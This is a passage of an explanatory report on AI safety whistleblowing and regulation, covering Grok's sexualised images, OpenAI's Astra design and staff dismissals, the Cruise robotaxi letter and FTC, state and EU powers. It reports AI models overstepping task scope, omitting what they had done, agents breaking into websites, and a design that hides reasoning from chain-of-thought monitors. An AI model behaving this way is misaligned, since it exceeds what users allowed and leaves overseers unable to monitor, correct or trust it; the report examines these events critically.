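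At X, safety teams repeatedly warned managers that the AI tools could let users make illegal sexual images of children or celebrities. X's filters mostly caught child abuse images by matching them against a database of known ones, which wouldn't include newly generated pictures. But two sources told Siddiqui and colleagues that the safety teams struggled to work out whom to contact at xAI. For most of 2025, xAI's own AI safety team had two or three people.

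The xAI case looks more like Jones's experience at Microsoft than like Meta's approved rulebook. There is no report that an ethics office had cleared the images, or that xAI had such an office. Yet finding the right team might not have helped much. In *Elon Musk's xAI under fire for failing to rein in 'digital undressing'*, a CNN report, Gold quotes a source who said staff had consistently raised concerns about inappropriate content with Musk himself. Another source said Musk had long been unhappy about "over-censoring" and had complained at a recent meeting about restrictions on Grok's image generator. Around that time, three people working on safety at xAI announced that they were leaving, for reasons CNN does not give.

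In December, xAI built its image-editing tools into X for anyone with an account to use. The Centre for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in the 11 days from December 29, including 23,000 that appeared to show children. It is hard to judge age from a generated picture, but even if the count is far too high, there would still be thousands of such images.

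xAI answered CNN's questions with an automatic email that read "Legacy Media Lies", and neither Musk nor xAI replied to the Post. Musk said publicly that he was "not aware of any naked underage images" from Grok, and that the company fixed the bug whenever someone tricked the chatbot into doing something unexpected. His denial is narrower than the accusation, which included children in underwear or sexual poses. Steven Adler, the former OpenAI safety researcher, told CNN that a company could certainly build filters to detect children in pictures, but that they would slow Grok down and sometimes block harmless requests. That is a real cost, though a small one next to the harm.

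Governments responded within days. India's technology ministry ordered X to review Grok, Malaysia's communications regulator began an investigation, and Ofcom, Britain's media regulator, urgently contacted Musk's companies. Ofcom, the European Commission and California's attorney general later opened formal investigations. A Brazilian legislator called for the authorities to suspend Grok on X, according to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*.

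X then announced that it would block edits putting real people in revealing clothing wherever such images were illegal. Nine reporters tested Grok afterwards and found that its public account on X produced fewer of these images, but that the chatbot still made them, even when the reporters warned that the people shown did not consent (Reuters, *Elon Musk’s Grok still produces sexualised images at times*). xAI also began hiring more safety staff.

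Regulators could learn of the images without an insider, because anyone on X could see them, and they had begun their inquiries before the Post published its account of the warnings. The former employees' accounts are more useful for judging whether the company knew the risk when it launched the tools, because Musk has described Grok's failures as unexpected bugs. X's safety teams reportedly put some of their warnings in writing, so an investigator who obtained those messages could check who had received them before December.

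## What do the Astra report and three dismissals at OpenAI show?

Only people with inside access knew how OpenAI had built its next model, Astra, whereas anyone on X could see the pictures Grok made. On September 1, 2026, shortly before the release, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in 'Astra' Model Sparks Security Concerns* described part of the design that would make the model's reasoning harder to follow. A month later, news broke that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers who had co-written a paper on the same problem.

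The source of the leak is unknown, so it is unclear whether the Astra report and the three dismissals are connected. None of the three researchers says they went to the press, which means this is not a known case of an employee taking a complaint about a specific launch outside the company. The case is still relevant to launches because it concerns whom safety staff may talk to about a model, and how. OpenAI and the people it dismissed disagree about whether the rules on this were clear.

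### The report on Astra

OpenAI had used a technique called recurrent depth in part of Astra. A model built this way runs some of its layers several times, which can give better answers for the same computing power. The repeated passes use numbers rather than words, so part of the reasoning never appears in the chain of thought, the written steps that people and monitoring programs read to check what a model is doing.

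Most of the critics worried about what would follow Astra. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step* that several experts feared other companies would copy the technique and take it further, until nobody could follow a model's reasoning. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that, if the report was true, OpenAI had apparently crossed one of the AI industry's few red lines. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a Washington think tank, pointed to the Hugging Face hack in July, when reading the models' chains of thought was one of the few ways investigators could work out what had happened.

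OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and several colleagues accused The Information of causing undue alarm. They said OpenAI had limited its use of the technique to keep Astra's reasoning legible. Pachocki expected monitoring to become harder anyway, for reasons unrelated to the design. He promised to share more about Astra's architecture later.

If the limit works as described, it resolves the worry about Astra but does little about the precedent. OpenAI could loosen the limit in its next model, and competitors never agreed to it.

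There is also some evidence that monitoring had already become harder. In their letter about the dismissals, Korbak and colleagues mention that one of them had tried to find the root cause of a "drop" in how well the chain of thought of "Astra-class models" could be monitored. They don't blame recurrent depth for the drop, and Pachocki may be right that it had other causes. But OpenAI staff were evidently investigating a problem similar to the one in the news.

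OpenAI released Astra later that month, so the leak failed if whoever was behind it hoped to stop the launch. In response to the article, the chief scientist said publicly that OpenAI had limited the technique, and outsiders can now hold the company to that statement.

### Three dismissals and two accounts

The Wall Street Journal first reported the dismissals on October 1. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face hack, and Jasmine Wang was a program manager on the safety team, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI said at the time that they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". On October 2, Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) repeated reports that some material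 might have gone to an outside AI safety organisation.

On October 8 the three published a letter to the board's Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and a body called the Mission Advisory Council. OpenAI answered on X the next morning.

OpenAI and the researchers disagree mainly about the rules. OpenAI wrote that a "thorough investigation" had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", as quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). The researchers replied that the Hugging Face investigation was unprecedented and that OpenAI was still developing its policies during the work. Both could be partly right, because OpenAI may have had a clear general rule about confidential documents but not yet settled what an outside investigator could see. OpenAI could clear up much of this by publishing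 the rules it relied on and the dates they took effect.

The researchers also chose their words carefully. They wrote that Korbak "made every effort" to follow the policies, and that they don't believe they dealt with outsiders beyond the mandates of their jobs. Both statements are weaker than saying that none of them broke a rule.

OpenAI had asked METR, an evaluation group, to investigate the hack independently, and Korbak was METR's technical contact. He says OpenAI told him verbally that it was dismissing him because of the way he communicated with METR, and gave him no further detail. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. By his account, OpenAI objected to how he communicated, so it may have accepted that he had to talk to METR but disliked what he sent or the means he used. Forlini reports that OpenAI told Fortune it had found a pattern of misconduct by the three, but that it did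 not link the dismissals to METR or the hack.

Balesni's outside contacts were instead part of his work with other AI companies on commitments to keep models' reasoning readable. According to the letter, he coordinated this with board members and top executives, checked in with his managers, and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. This defence is stronger than Korbak's because several senior people could confirm it. But the letter describes an "understanding" that they supported the work, and mentions no written permission. Balesni believes that OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. OpenAI denies this, saying in the statement quoted by ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

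Wang says OpenAI told her she was dismissed for accessing an executive's email. According to the researchers, the executive had given her access for recruiting, and the IT department failed to remove it when she no longer needed it and asked them to. They say the executive's mailbox and her own appeared as one on her screen, and she opened a sensitive message by accident. She told the executive within minutes and asked IT again to remove her access. Her requests to IT and her message to the executive would have left records, so OpenAI should be able to confirm or refute most of this account. Its public statement doesn't mention the mailbox.

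OpenAI's public statement doesn't accuse the three researchers of leaking the Astra story, and they deny doing so. They say the article undermined their efforts to get companies to agree on limits. This is plausible, since a company may stop discussing its designs with rivals if it expects to read about them in the news. But people who feared unreadable models could also have seen a good reason to expose one, so motive is weak evidence either way. The researchers also mention a rumour about a "shared board-level memo", which they say rests on a mistaken assumption. They say nobody at OpenAI raised it with them.

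### The Signal chats

The Journal reported more details on October 22, which EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026) summarises. OpenAI's security staff had asked the researchers to unlock their personal phones, and found that some of them had turned on disappearing messages in chats with Ryan Greenblatt, an outside AI safety researcher. The chats were on Signal, an encrypted messaging app that OpenAI considered unapproved. OpenAI said that the use of Signal was not the sole reason for the dismissals, so the headline on the Hindustan Times reprint, *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* (2026), slightly overstates the chats' role.

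This is the most specific allegation to become public, and it helps OpenAI's case. A company can't check what its staff told an outsider if the messages have deleted themselves, and OpenAI had just had a serious security failure. But many people use disappearing messages for ordinary privacy, and using them doesn't show that anyone sent anything confidential. The chats might also explain what OpenAI meant by the "way" Korbak communicated, but the ones described were with Greenblatt, not METR.

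OpenAI has not publicly disclosed what information the three mishandled, who received it, or which rule each of them broke. It also hasn't published the findings of its investigation, so outsiders can't judge whether the offences were serious enough for dismissal or whether other staff had done the same things without punishment. Employee privacy is normally a fair reason for saying little, but it is a weaker one here because all three have discussed their cases in public. OpenAI might still be protecting the information itself, though it could surely say which rule each person broke without revealing it.

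Without those facts, neither side's explanation deserves much confidence. The researchers' account is more detailed and easier to test, but they had a strong incentive to leave out anything that looked bad. Their letter also came out two weeks before the public heard about Signal.

### How unclear rules affect a launch

Outside evaluators are among the few people who can independently examine a model before its release. They depend on staff to tell them how the model works and where to look for problems. An employee who isn't sure whether a frank message breaks a rule will probably send a vaguer one or wait for a lawyer to approve the original. OpenAI tested GPT-4o for about a week, and on a schedule like that the lawyer's answer could easily arrive after the launch.

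The same uncertainty can stop employees from raising objections inside the company. To object to a launch, an employee usually has to share something sensitive, such as a bad test result or a draft risk evaluation, and some recipients may not have clearance to see it. If staff don't know what counts as mishandling, it is safest for them to keep the result within their own team.

Wang's case could have a particularly bad effect. If her account is accurate, she reported her own mistake within minutes, and OpenAI then cited her access to the mailbox as its reason for dismissing her. Her former colleagues might reasonably conclude that it's safer not to admit mistakes. OpenAI may have had much better grounds, but staff who never hear them will draw the same conclusion.

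None of this means that safety researchers should be exempt from confidentiality rules. An unreleased model's design is valuable to competitors, and details of a security hole are useful to attackers. If OpenAI let its safety staff decide what to share, it would be relying on the judgment of every one of them. The evidence that the dismissals frightened people is also thin, because it comes mainly from the three researchers, who were no longer at OpenAI.

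They asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations, which it could do without admitting fault. They also asked the company to keep Sam Altman's September 12 promise to give independent evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. EconoTimes reported in late October that OpenAI was finalising contracts with outside safety assessors, but gave no date. A contract could help staff as well as assessors if it specifies who may send what, and through which app.

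### The successor that OpenAI withheld

OpenAI's handling of the next Astra model reflects better on its internal channels. In late September, within days of the dismissals, the company withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, which its own researchers had raised concerns about. According to *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* (Kobie, 2026), the model didn't keep to the scope of its tasks and didn't report things it had or hadn't done.

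Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, described a trade-off in which OpenAI wanted a model that stayed within scope but didn't become lazy whenever it "hits friction". The fault was close to a selling point, because customers want an agent that keeps going when a task gets difficult. A product team could easily have argued that users would prefer the more persistent model, much as user approval had outweighed expert testers' unease before the flattering GPT-4o update in 2025. This time the objectors could point to the model's poor results on alignment tests as well as a feeling that something was off.

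The timing also helped them. Besides the intrusions into US government websites, OpenAI had recently admitted that its agents had broken into an Australian health statistics site and leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users. The company would have found it hard to explain releasing a model known to overstep its instructions. It also already had a new model to sell, since Astra was only a few weeks old. However, it gave up a launch at its developer conference on September 29.

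Two OpenAI employees had raised another objection earlier in the year, without success. *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), a New York Times article carried by The Straits Times, describes emails they sent to top executives months before the company's models went rogue. They worried that OpenAI wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives told them that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The New York Times' reporters saw the emails, so the warning is well documented, but it isn't known who showed them to the newspaper. OpenAI now says it is committed to safety and acts promptly on problems that people report.

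Both objections were about models acting beyond anyone's control, and both reached people with power over the schedule. The July hack is the most likely reason the results differed. When the two employees asked executives to slow a release, they were warning about something that hadn't happened yet, but by September it had happened in public. It may also have mattered who objected, since the head of safety systems has a standing in launch decisions that two employees writing emails don't. Neither explanation is very reassuring, because an internal channel is most valuable before the first accident, and an employee shouldn't need to run a department to get an answer about monitoring.

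### What employees told Axios in November

On November 24, Mills (2026) reported on a wider disagreement for Axios in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*. More than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates told her that many employees no longer believed the most powerful unreleased models could be safely released. Multiple employees felt that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were, and researchers feared that executives would choose profits over safety.

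Mills has too many sources for this to be easily dismissed as the view of a few malcontents, though some of them may not have worked at the two companies. But they weren't objecting to a particular launch. Mills doesn't identify a model with a planned launch date, or describe an objection that a particular executive received and rejected. Her article is therefore good evidence that staff were worried, but only weak evidence of how well either company's internal channels worked.

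The views of researchers and executives also overlapped. The researchers disagreed among themselves, with some thinking the problems fixable and others wanting their companies to stop training new models altogether. Some senior people had said similar things in public. Altman had praised his chief scientist's proposal for industry-wide limits on AI development, and Anthropic's alignment lead had written that development was becoming "too fast for us to keep safe". The companies had not released the models in question, so executives and worried staff agreed, for the time being, on the one decision already taken. But the staff didn't trust the executives to keep holding the models back once a competitor launched something better or investors grew impatient.

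OpenAI told Axios it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might hold models back even at a cost, and pointed to a recent delay in training one. Its spokesperson added that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". This is a good argument against keeping the strongest models for use inside the companies. Unreleased models carried out the Hugging Face hack, so a check done only before launch would have come too late. A company that never plans to launch a model may never do that check.

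Keeping models internal would also make outsiders more dependent on staff. The public can't test a model that stays inside the company, and would hear about a fault only after an accident or if an evaluator or employee spoke up. Rules about talking to outsiders would then matter even more than they do for a product on sale.

People were evidently still willing to talk to a reporter less than two months after the dismissals became public, which counts against the idea that OpenAI had frightened everyone into silence. But they spoke anonymously, and readers can't check much of what they said. Korbak and Balesni had been dealing with outside experts under their own names, as part of their jobs, and their managers knew about at least some of it. If staff now see that kind of contact as riskier than talking anonymously to a reporter, OpenAI may end up with more leaks and less useful scrutiny.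 That is a guess, since Mills' sources might have spoken to her anyway.

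## What can a regulator do with an employee's complaint about a launch?

Some regulators can order a company to change a product, while a reporter can only embarrass it into doing so. A regulator's power depends largely on whether the law involves it before or after the launch. If a company needs a licence to sell a product, the regulator can refuse to grant one, and an employee's warning may arrive before the public has used the product. Most countries require this kind of approval for new medicines, and California requires it for driverless taxis. But an American company can release a chatbot or image generator without anyone's permission, and a regulator that later learns of a fault has to find that the company has broken a law before it can order a change.

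A warning may not stop a launch even under licensing, which seems the better system for an employee with an objection. In 2022 a licensing regulator in California approved a company's robotaxis two weeks after receiving a warning that they weren't ready.

### The letter about Cruise

On May 19, 2022, the California Public Utilities Commission received an anonymous letter in its whistleblower inbox. The writer claimed to work at Cruise, a self-driving car company majority-owned by General Motors. Cruise was waiting for a permit to charge passengers for driverless rides in San Francisco. The Wall Street Journal first reported the letter in July. The fullest account is Creative Collaboration's *Cruise accused of ‘chaotic’ safety culture by alleged whisleblower* (2022), a repost of an Automotive News article.

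The writer's most specific claim was that Cruise's cars regularly got stuck in traffic lanes, alone or in clusters, where they could block emergency vehicles. Cruise called this a "Vehicle Retrieval Event". Staff could sometimes steer the car to safety remotely, but in some cases the backup systems also failed and the car stayed there until someone towed it, according to passages quoted in The Drive's *Tipster Claims Cruise Self-Driving Taxis Launched Too Soon, Still Have Big Problems*.

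The writer also said that Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, encouraged staff to raise safety concerns, and that signs around the office told them to use the internal process. But one documented concern had gone unaddressed for six months, and the writer had come to think that such reports "would remain in triage indefinitely". They said Cruise hid crash information from people who worked on critical safety systems. Employees "generally do not believe we are ready to launch to the public", the writer said, but were afraid to admit it because of what leaders and investors expected.

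Nobody has publicly confirmed that the writer worked at Cruise. The Wall Street Journal couldn't verify it, according to Jalopnik's *Whistleblower Says GM's Cruise Isn't Taking Safety Seriously Enough* (2022), and the commission wouldn't say whether it had done so. The writer had offered to help prove their identity but didn't respond to Automotive News. A regulator could have checked the claims about stranded cars and a safety report filed six months earlier, because Cruise would have had records of both. But the claim about what employees thought was, in the writer's words, a "subjective opinion" based on conversations with colleagues.

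Cruise replied that its safety record, which several government agencies tracked and published, "speaks for itself". It also cited an April 2022 internal survey of more than 2,000 employees, in which 94% of respondents agreed that "Safety is a top priority here". This is some evidence against the description of Cruise as chaotic. But someone could agree with the statement and still think the cars needed another six months, and a survey run by the employer is a poor way to find out whether staff are afraid to speak. In the published replies, Cruise didn't address the neglected safety report.

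### Why the permit went ahead

The California Public Utilities Commission circulated a draft decision on the permit on April 29 and took public comments until May 19, the day the letter arrived. The letter went to a different inbox from the comments. Four commissioners approved the permit on June 2, and *Resolution TL-19137* (2022), the final decision, doesn't mention the letter. On June 30, someone who described sending such a letter complained on Reddit that the agency hadn't replied. A spokesperson said in July that the agency was looking into the concerns, but didn't say whether the commissioners had known about them when they voted.

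If the commissioners didn't know about the complaint, the regulator, like some of the companies, failed to get a warning to the people making the decision. At Google, the executives who approved Bard may never have read the reviewers' recommendation to block it. An official whistleblower inbox fails in the same way if nobody forwards an urgent message to the decision-makers in time.

The letter might not have stopped the permit even if all four had read it. The San Francisco Taxi Workers Alliance made a similar argument openly, asking the commission to refuse the permit until it had more data and had investigated several incidents. The commission answered that its rules didn't require a company to drive a certain number of miles or meet any other operational threshold, so the request gave it no basis for refusal. The rules required a complete application, a permit from California's Department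 of Motor Vehicles (DMV), and a reasonable plan for protecting passengers. Cruise had provided all three, and the letter's claim that the company wasn't ready didn't contradict that.

California also divides the regulation of driverless cars between two agencies. The commission oversees passenger service, while the DMV is responsible for the safety of the technology and had already given Cruise its permit. A car that freezes in the road has a technical fault, so it might have been better to send the complaint to the DMV, or at least to copy the DMV on it. But the commission has a broad mandate to protect the public and could have used it to ask Cruise about the stranded cars.

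The letter could also have been useful because the commission admitted it had too little data to describe how driverless cars affected safety overall. Self-driving cars had covered fewer than 2 million miles in its pilot programmes, and Cruise accounted for less than 1% of that. An internal count of retrieval events would have helped a great deal. San Francisco, Sacramento, and the transport departments of Oakland and Los Angeles had asked the commission to make Cruise seek further approval before it expanded beyond 30 cars. The commission didn't impose that condition, and evidence that the cars got stuck in groups would have strengthened the cities' case.

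The commission had a reasonable argument for going ahead, because a small trial at night was a cautious way to gather the missing data, provided that somebody acted on the results. The permit covered up to 30 cars, driving from 10 p.m. to 6 a.m. at no more than 30 miles per hour, outside the dense downtown core and not in heavy rain or fog. Cruise needed approval to change any of those conditions except the number of cars, and the commission could suspend the permit at any time.

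### What happened to the service

On June 28, several Cruise cars stopped together at a San Francisco intersection and blocked traffic until employees moved them. The jam lasted hours, according to The Detroit Bureau, and Cruise apologised. The letter had described this failure almost six weeks earlier, so the incident supports the letter's claim. It doesn't settle whether Cruise launched too soon, because a regulator could accept an occasional blocked street to learn how the cars performed.

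The service later collapsed after a different kind of accident. On October 2, 2023, a car with a human driver hit a woman and threw her in front of a Cruise robotaxi, which ran over her and stopped. The robotaxi then misclassified the crash as a side impact and pulled over with her underneath, dragging her 20 feet. Fortune (2024) reported that Cruise at first told some regulators only that the car had stopped.

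The California DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24. *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) lists several legal grounds, including that the cars weren't safe for public use and that the manufacturer had misrepresented safety information. In June 2024 the commission fined Cruise $112,500 for withholding information, the maximum penalty of $7,500 a day for 15 days (Claims Journal, 2024). Cruise's permit to carry passengers was still suspended then, according to NBC Bay Area. That December, GM (2024) announced that it would stop funding the robotaxi business, citing the time and money the business would need.

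This doesn't prove the letter was right. The writer had warned about stranded cars and neglected safety reports, whereas the 2023 crash involved a car that moved when it should have stayed still. Hiding crash information from engineers, if Cruise did that, is also different from giving regulators an incomplete account. The commission isn't known to have published any finding on the letter.

The DMV's response does show how licensing gives a regulator power over a company. The department got the driverless cars off the road in three weeks without going to court, and Cruise had to satisfy it before they could return. The fine was tiny for a company owned by General Motors, but Cruise couldn't run a robotaxi business without the permits.

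### What the FTC can do

Chatbots don't need a licence in the US, so no agency can suspend one's licence. The FTC has done more about consumer AI products than any other US agency. It enforces Section 5 of the FTC Act, a general ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. It is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause consumers substantial injury that they can't reasonably avoid and that the benefits don't outweigh.

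These tests suit some launch complaints much better than others. If a company advertises an app as safe for children while its own testers report sexual content, the FTC can compare the advertisement with the reports. Shane Jones gave the FTC that kind of material about Copilot Designer. A complaint that a model needed another month of testing is harder to act on, because the FTC would still have to identify a misleading claim or an injury to consumers.

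An FTC investigation usually begins with a civil investigative demand, a form of subpoena that can require documents, written answers and testimony. If the commissioners think the company broke the law, they can issue a complaint. Many companies settle and accept an order that restricts what they do for years. If a company fights, the case goes before a judge inside the agency, and the commissioners can order the company to stop the practice. The company may appeal to a federal court. The FTC can also ask a federal judge for an injunction, which is its quickest way to stop something harmful.

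A regulator can order a company to stop using a product, which has much the same effect as a recall. In December 2023 the FTC announced a settlement that banned the pharmacy chain Rite Aid for five years from using facial recognition to watch its customers, after the system had wrongly flagged shoppers as thieves. Rite Aid said it had stopped using the system more than three years earlier. The ban may have deterred other shops, but it came too late to help the customers whom staff had followed or searched.

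FTC investigations can lead to civil penalties, according to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026), which summarises reports by CBS and ABC, but the agency generally can't impose them for a first violation of Section 5. It can seek them when a company breaks an existing order or a specific rule, such as the one on children's online privacy, or knowingly does something the FTC has already condemned in another case and warned the company about. The maximum is then more than $50,000 per violation, so the total can be large for a product with millions of users.

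Congress never gave the FTC the power to approve or block a model before launch. A developer doesn't have to submit a model for review and can launch during an investigation. To stop a launch, the agency has to persuade a judge or get the developer to agree.

### The investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic

On September 30, 2026, the FTC confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over risks their products might pose to consumers. A spokesperson declined to say more, according to the Associated Press' *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026).

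Two weeks later, on October 14, the agency sent civil investigative demands to the two companies. Each was more than 50 pages long, according to Curi's *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (2026), which relied on one unnamed person familiar with the matter. The FTC wanted marketing materials and documents about security incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. It also planned to make top executives testify and to send demands to outside AI organisations. Bot Mutiny's summary lists METR as one of them. A spokesperson confirmed the subpoenas, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, but not the details from Curi's source.

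No employee complaint is known to have prompted the FTC's investigation. Walker (2026) reports in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* that it began before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face hack on July 21. If so, the Astra leak, Jacob Coxon's resignation and the dismissal of the three OpenAI researchers all came too late to have caused it. Somebody may have complained confidentially, but the FTC hasn't said so, and the companies' security incidents would be reason enough to keep investigating.

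Staff objections that fail inside the company could still become important evidence if someone wrote them down. The FTC can ask for both marketing materials and internal safety documents, then compare what a company told customers with what it knew. An engineer's email warning that a safeguard didn't work would help with that comparison, even if the engineer never thought of contacting a regulator. New Mexico similarly obtained the messages of Meta's safety officials through its lawsuit.

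Curi reports that the FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, has echoed the view that companies shouldn't release unsafe AI. But according to Walker, he has also accused AI firms of trying to panic Americans into supporting regulation that would keep out smaller competitors. He might be more sceptical of an employee warning about a catastrophe than of one with evidence that an app misled parents.

State attorneys general enforce their own consumer protection laws and may move faster. On September 28, Florida's attorney general asked a court for a temporary injunction against OpenAI over allegedly inadequate safety measures, citing an Axios report on tens of thousands of potential security incidents at AI companies. Such an injunction can restrict a product long before the case is over, but a judge has to grant it. A group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI on the day the FTC sent its demands,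 alleging that it had misled users, including children, about the safety of ChatGPT. Neither case is known to have started with an employee.

### Where a complaint about a model can go now

Since January 2026, an employee in California has been able to cite a more specific state law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. Members of the public can also report incidents there. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a developer's failure to follow its own framework.

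That last provision could have changed the dispute over GPT-4o. Breaking OpenAI's testing rules, which were a voluntary promise in 2024, might now be illegal. But SB 53 is about catastrophic risks, such as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, so it offers little to someone worried about a flirtatious chatbot. It also doesn't require companies to get approval before a launch, and a company could pay the fine and leave the model on the market.

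New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, is similar. Large developers will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, and they can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation. The shorter deadline would help officials react to an accident, but companies won't need official permission before a launch.

The European Union's AI Office, part of the European Commission, has the strongest powers over a model already on sale. It supervises general-purpose AI models under the EU's AI Act. In November 2025 it opened an online tool through which people with a professional connection to a developer can report suspected breaches anonymously. Officials can send follow-up questions through it without learning who the person is, which might have helped with a letter like the one about Cruise. Under the Act, from August 2026 the Commission can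 demand information, evaluate a model, and require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers apply only to the European market, though a company might not want to maintain a separate version for the rest of the world.

| Recipient | Can it delay a launch? | Can it get a product withdrawn? |
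| --- | --- | --- |
| California's robotaxi regulators | Yes, by refusing a permit on grounds in their rules | Yes, by suspending the permit |
| FTC | Only if a court grants an injunction | Through an order, a settlement or a court |
| California's authorities under SB 53 | No | No, but the attorney general can seek penalties, or an injunction under other laws |
| New York's authorities under the RAISE Act, from 2027 | No | No, but they can seek penalties |
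| EU AI Office | It has no approval stage | Yes, within the EU |
| A member of Congress | No | No |

Legislators have the least direct power but are the easiest to interest in a complaint that no law covers. A congressional committee can demand documents and call executives to testify, and a company may withdraw a product that embarrasses it at a hearing. The White House can also pressure a company informally, as it did in June 2026 when it asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6. Informal pressure can work faster than a lawsuit, but it is unpredictable for both the employee and the company.

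Congress may create a regulator with more power over launches. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three major proposals from members, none of which is law. Each would let the government block dangerous models, and Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model.

### What makes a complaint usable

An official who receives a complaint has to find a legal duty that the company may have broken, and the employee can save time by naming it. "The launch was reckless" gives an official little to investigate, but "the company's published framework required this test before release, and nobody ran it" could describe a violation of SB 53. For a consumer app, the duty might be not to mislead parents about what the app produces. The Cruise letter didn't connect its facts to the permit rules, although those facts could have supported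 a question about Cruise's plan for protecting passengers.

The complaint also needs documents, or at least a precise description of them. The most useful would be the safety policy in force at the time, the dated test results, and the message showing who received the warning before the launch. The employee doesn't always have to copy these, and copying them can create legal trouble. If the regulator can legally demand records, a report's title, its date and the name of the person who holds it may be enough. Those details would also make an anonymous complaint easier to act on, since the official could check it without knowing who sent it.

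Finally, the recipient needs power over the product and enough time to use it. The Cruise writer chose an agency that could have refused the permit, but wrote only two weeks before the vote and to an inbox whose messages may not have reached the commissioners. Sending the same facts to the DMV and to the staff handling the application would have made action more likely. Chatbot launches usually don't require a regulator's vote, so the employee has to choose between a body that can fine the company, such as California's attorney general, and one that can restrict the product, such as the AI Office.

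An employee who accepts that the company followed its rules, but still thinks the model is too dangerous to release, may have no American law to cite. The EU's AI Office could evaluate the model and act on the risk alone, but an official at the FTC or in California would probably have to wait until the model hurt someone.

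## What protects an employee who goes to a regulator or a reporter?

US law protects employees best when the company they report has broken a law. A rushed launch may not break any, which can leave the regulator without a case and the employee without legal protection. If a company rushes its tests but completes them, or an executive knowingly accepts a risk, the company may be free to dismiss an employee who complains.

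The US has no single federal whistleblower law, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). Federal government employees are protected when they report a "substantial and specific danger" to the public, even if nobody has broken a law. Private-sector employees depend on separate statutes, which mostly cover particular kinds of wrongdoing, and most states protect only reports of illegal conduct. Sayidali and colleagues think it is unclear whether any law would have protected an OpenAI employee if one had foreseen the Hugging Face hack and warned a government body.

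### Why a regulator is usually safer than a reporter

Whistleblower laws usually specify who may receive a report, and they rarely include reporters. According to *Whistleblowing to the Media*, a guide from the whistleblower law firm Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto, going to the press doesn't trigger the same protection against retaliation as going to an agency. Even an anonymous leak is more likely to expose its source than a tip to the government is.

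Regulators and reporters are treated differently for a good reason. An agency can investigate a complaint without publishing a company's trade secrets or the details of an unfixed security hole, while a newspaper's readers include competitors and attackers. But going to a regulator may achieve less. Microsoft blocked several of Shane Jones's prompts within two days of a television network publishing them, and the FTC has never said what it did with his letter.

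Going to a reporter first can also cost a whistleblower money. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, pays awards to some people who report violations. The D.C. Circuit (2026), a federal appeals court, upheld the SEC's decision that a whistleblower known as Doe, who had gone to the media first, wasn't entitled to an award. Courthouse News reported that news organisations had backed Doe, arguing that the press often helps the SEC's work. According to Bloomberg Law's *Case* (2026), which appears to summarise the same ruling, the judges also told the SEC to reconsider his request for an exemption. Doe has since asked for more time to seek Supreme Court review. The case concerned an award, so it doesn't settle whether an employer may punish someone for talking to the press.

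### OpenAI's exit agreements

A contract can keep an employee quiet before retaliation becomes an issue. On May 17, 2024, four days after OpenAI launched GPT-4o, the reporter Kelsey Piper described in Vox an exit agreement that forbade departing OpenAI staff to criticise the company for the rest of their lives. Even admitting that the agreement existed was a violation, according to the passage quoted by Willison (2024). Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. For many, that stake was probably worth millions of dollars.

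Companies often offer departing staff extra money in return for silence. OpenAI instead threatened to take back pay that people had already earned. According to Business Insider, a California employment lawyer called this "egregious and unusual". An employee who resigned over a launch would have had to choose between explaining why and keeping their equity. Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign an agreement to stay silent and was prepared to lose his equity.

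Sam Altman replied on X that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. He admitted that the exit documents had contained a provision for cancelling it, and wrote, "i did not know this was happening and i should have", quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. A few days later, Vox published leaked company papers, including incorporation documents that Altman had signed in April 2023 for the holding company that handled OpenAI's equity. Passages in those documents gave the company very broad powers. Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent* treats the papers as a sign that he did know.

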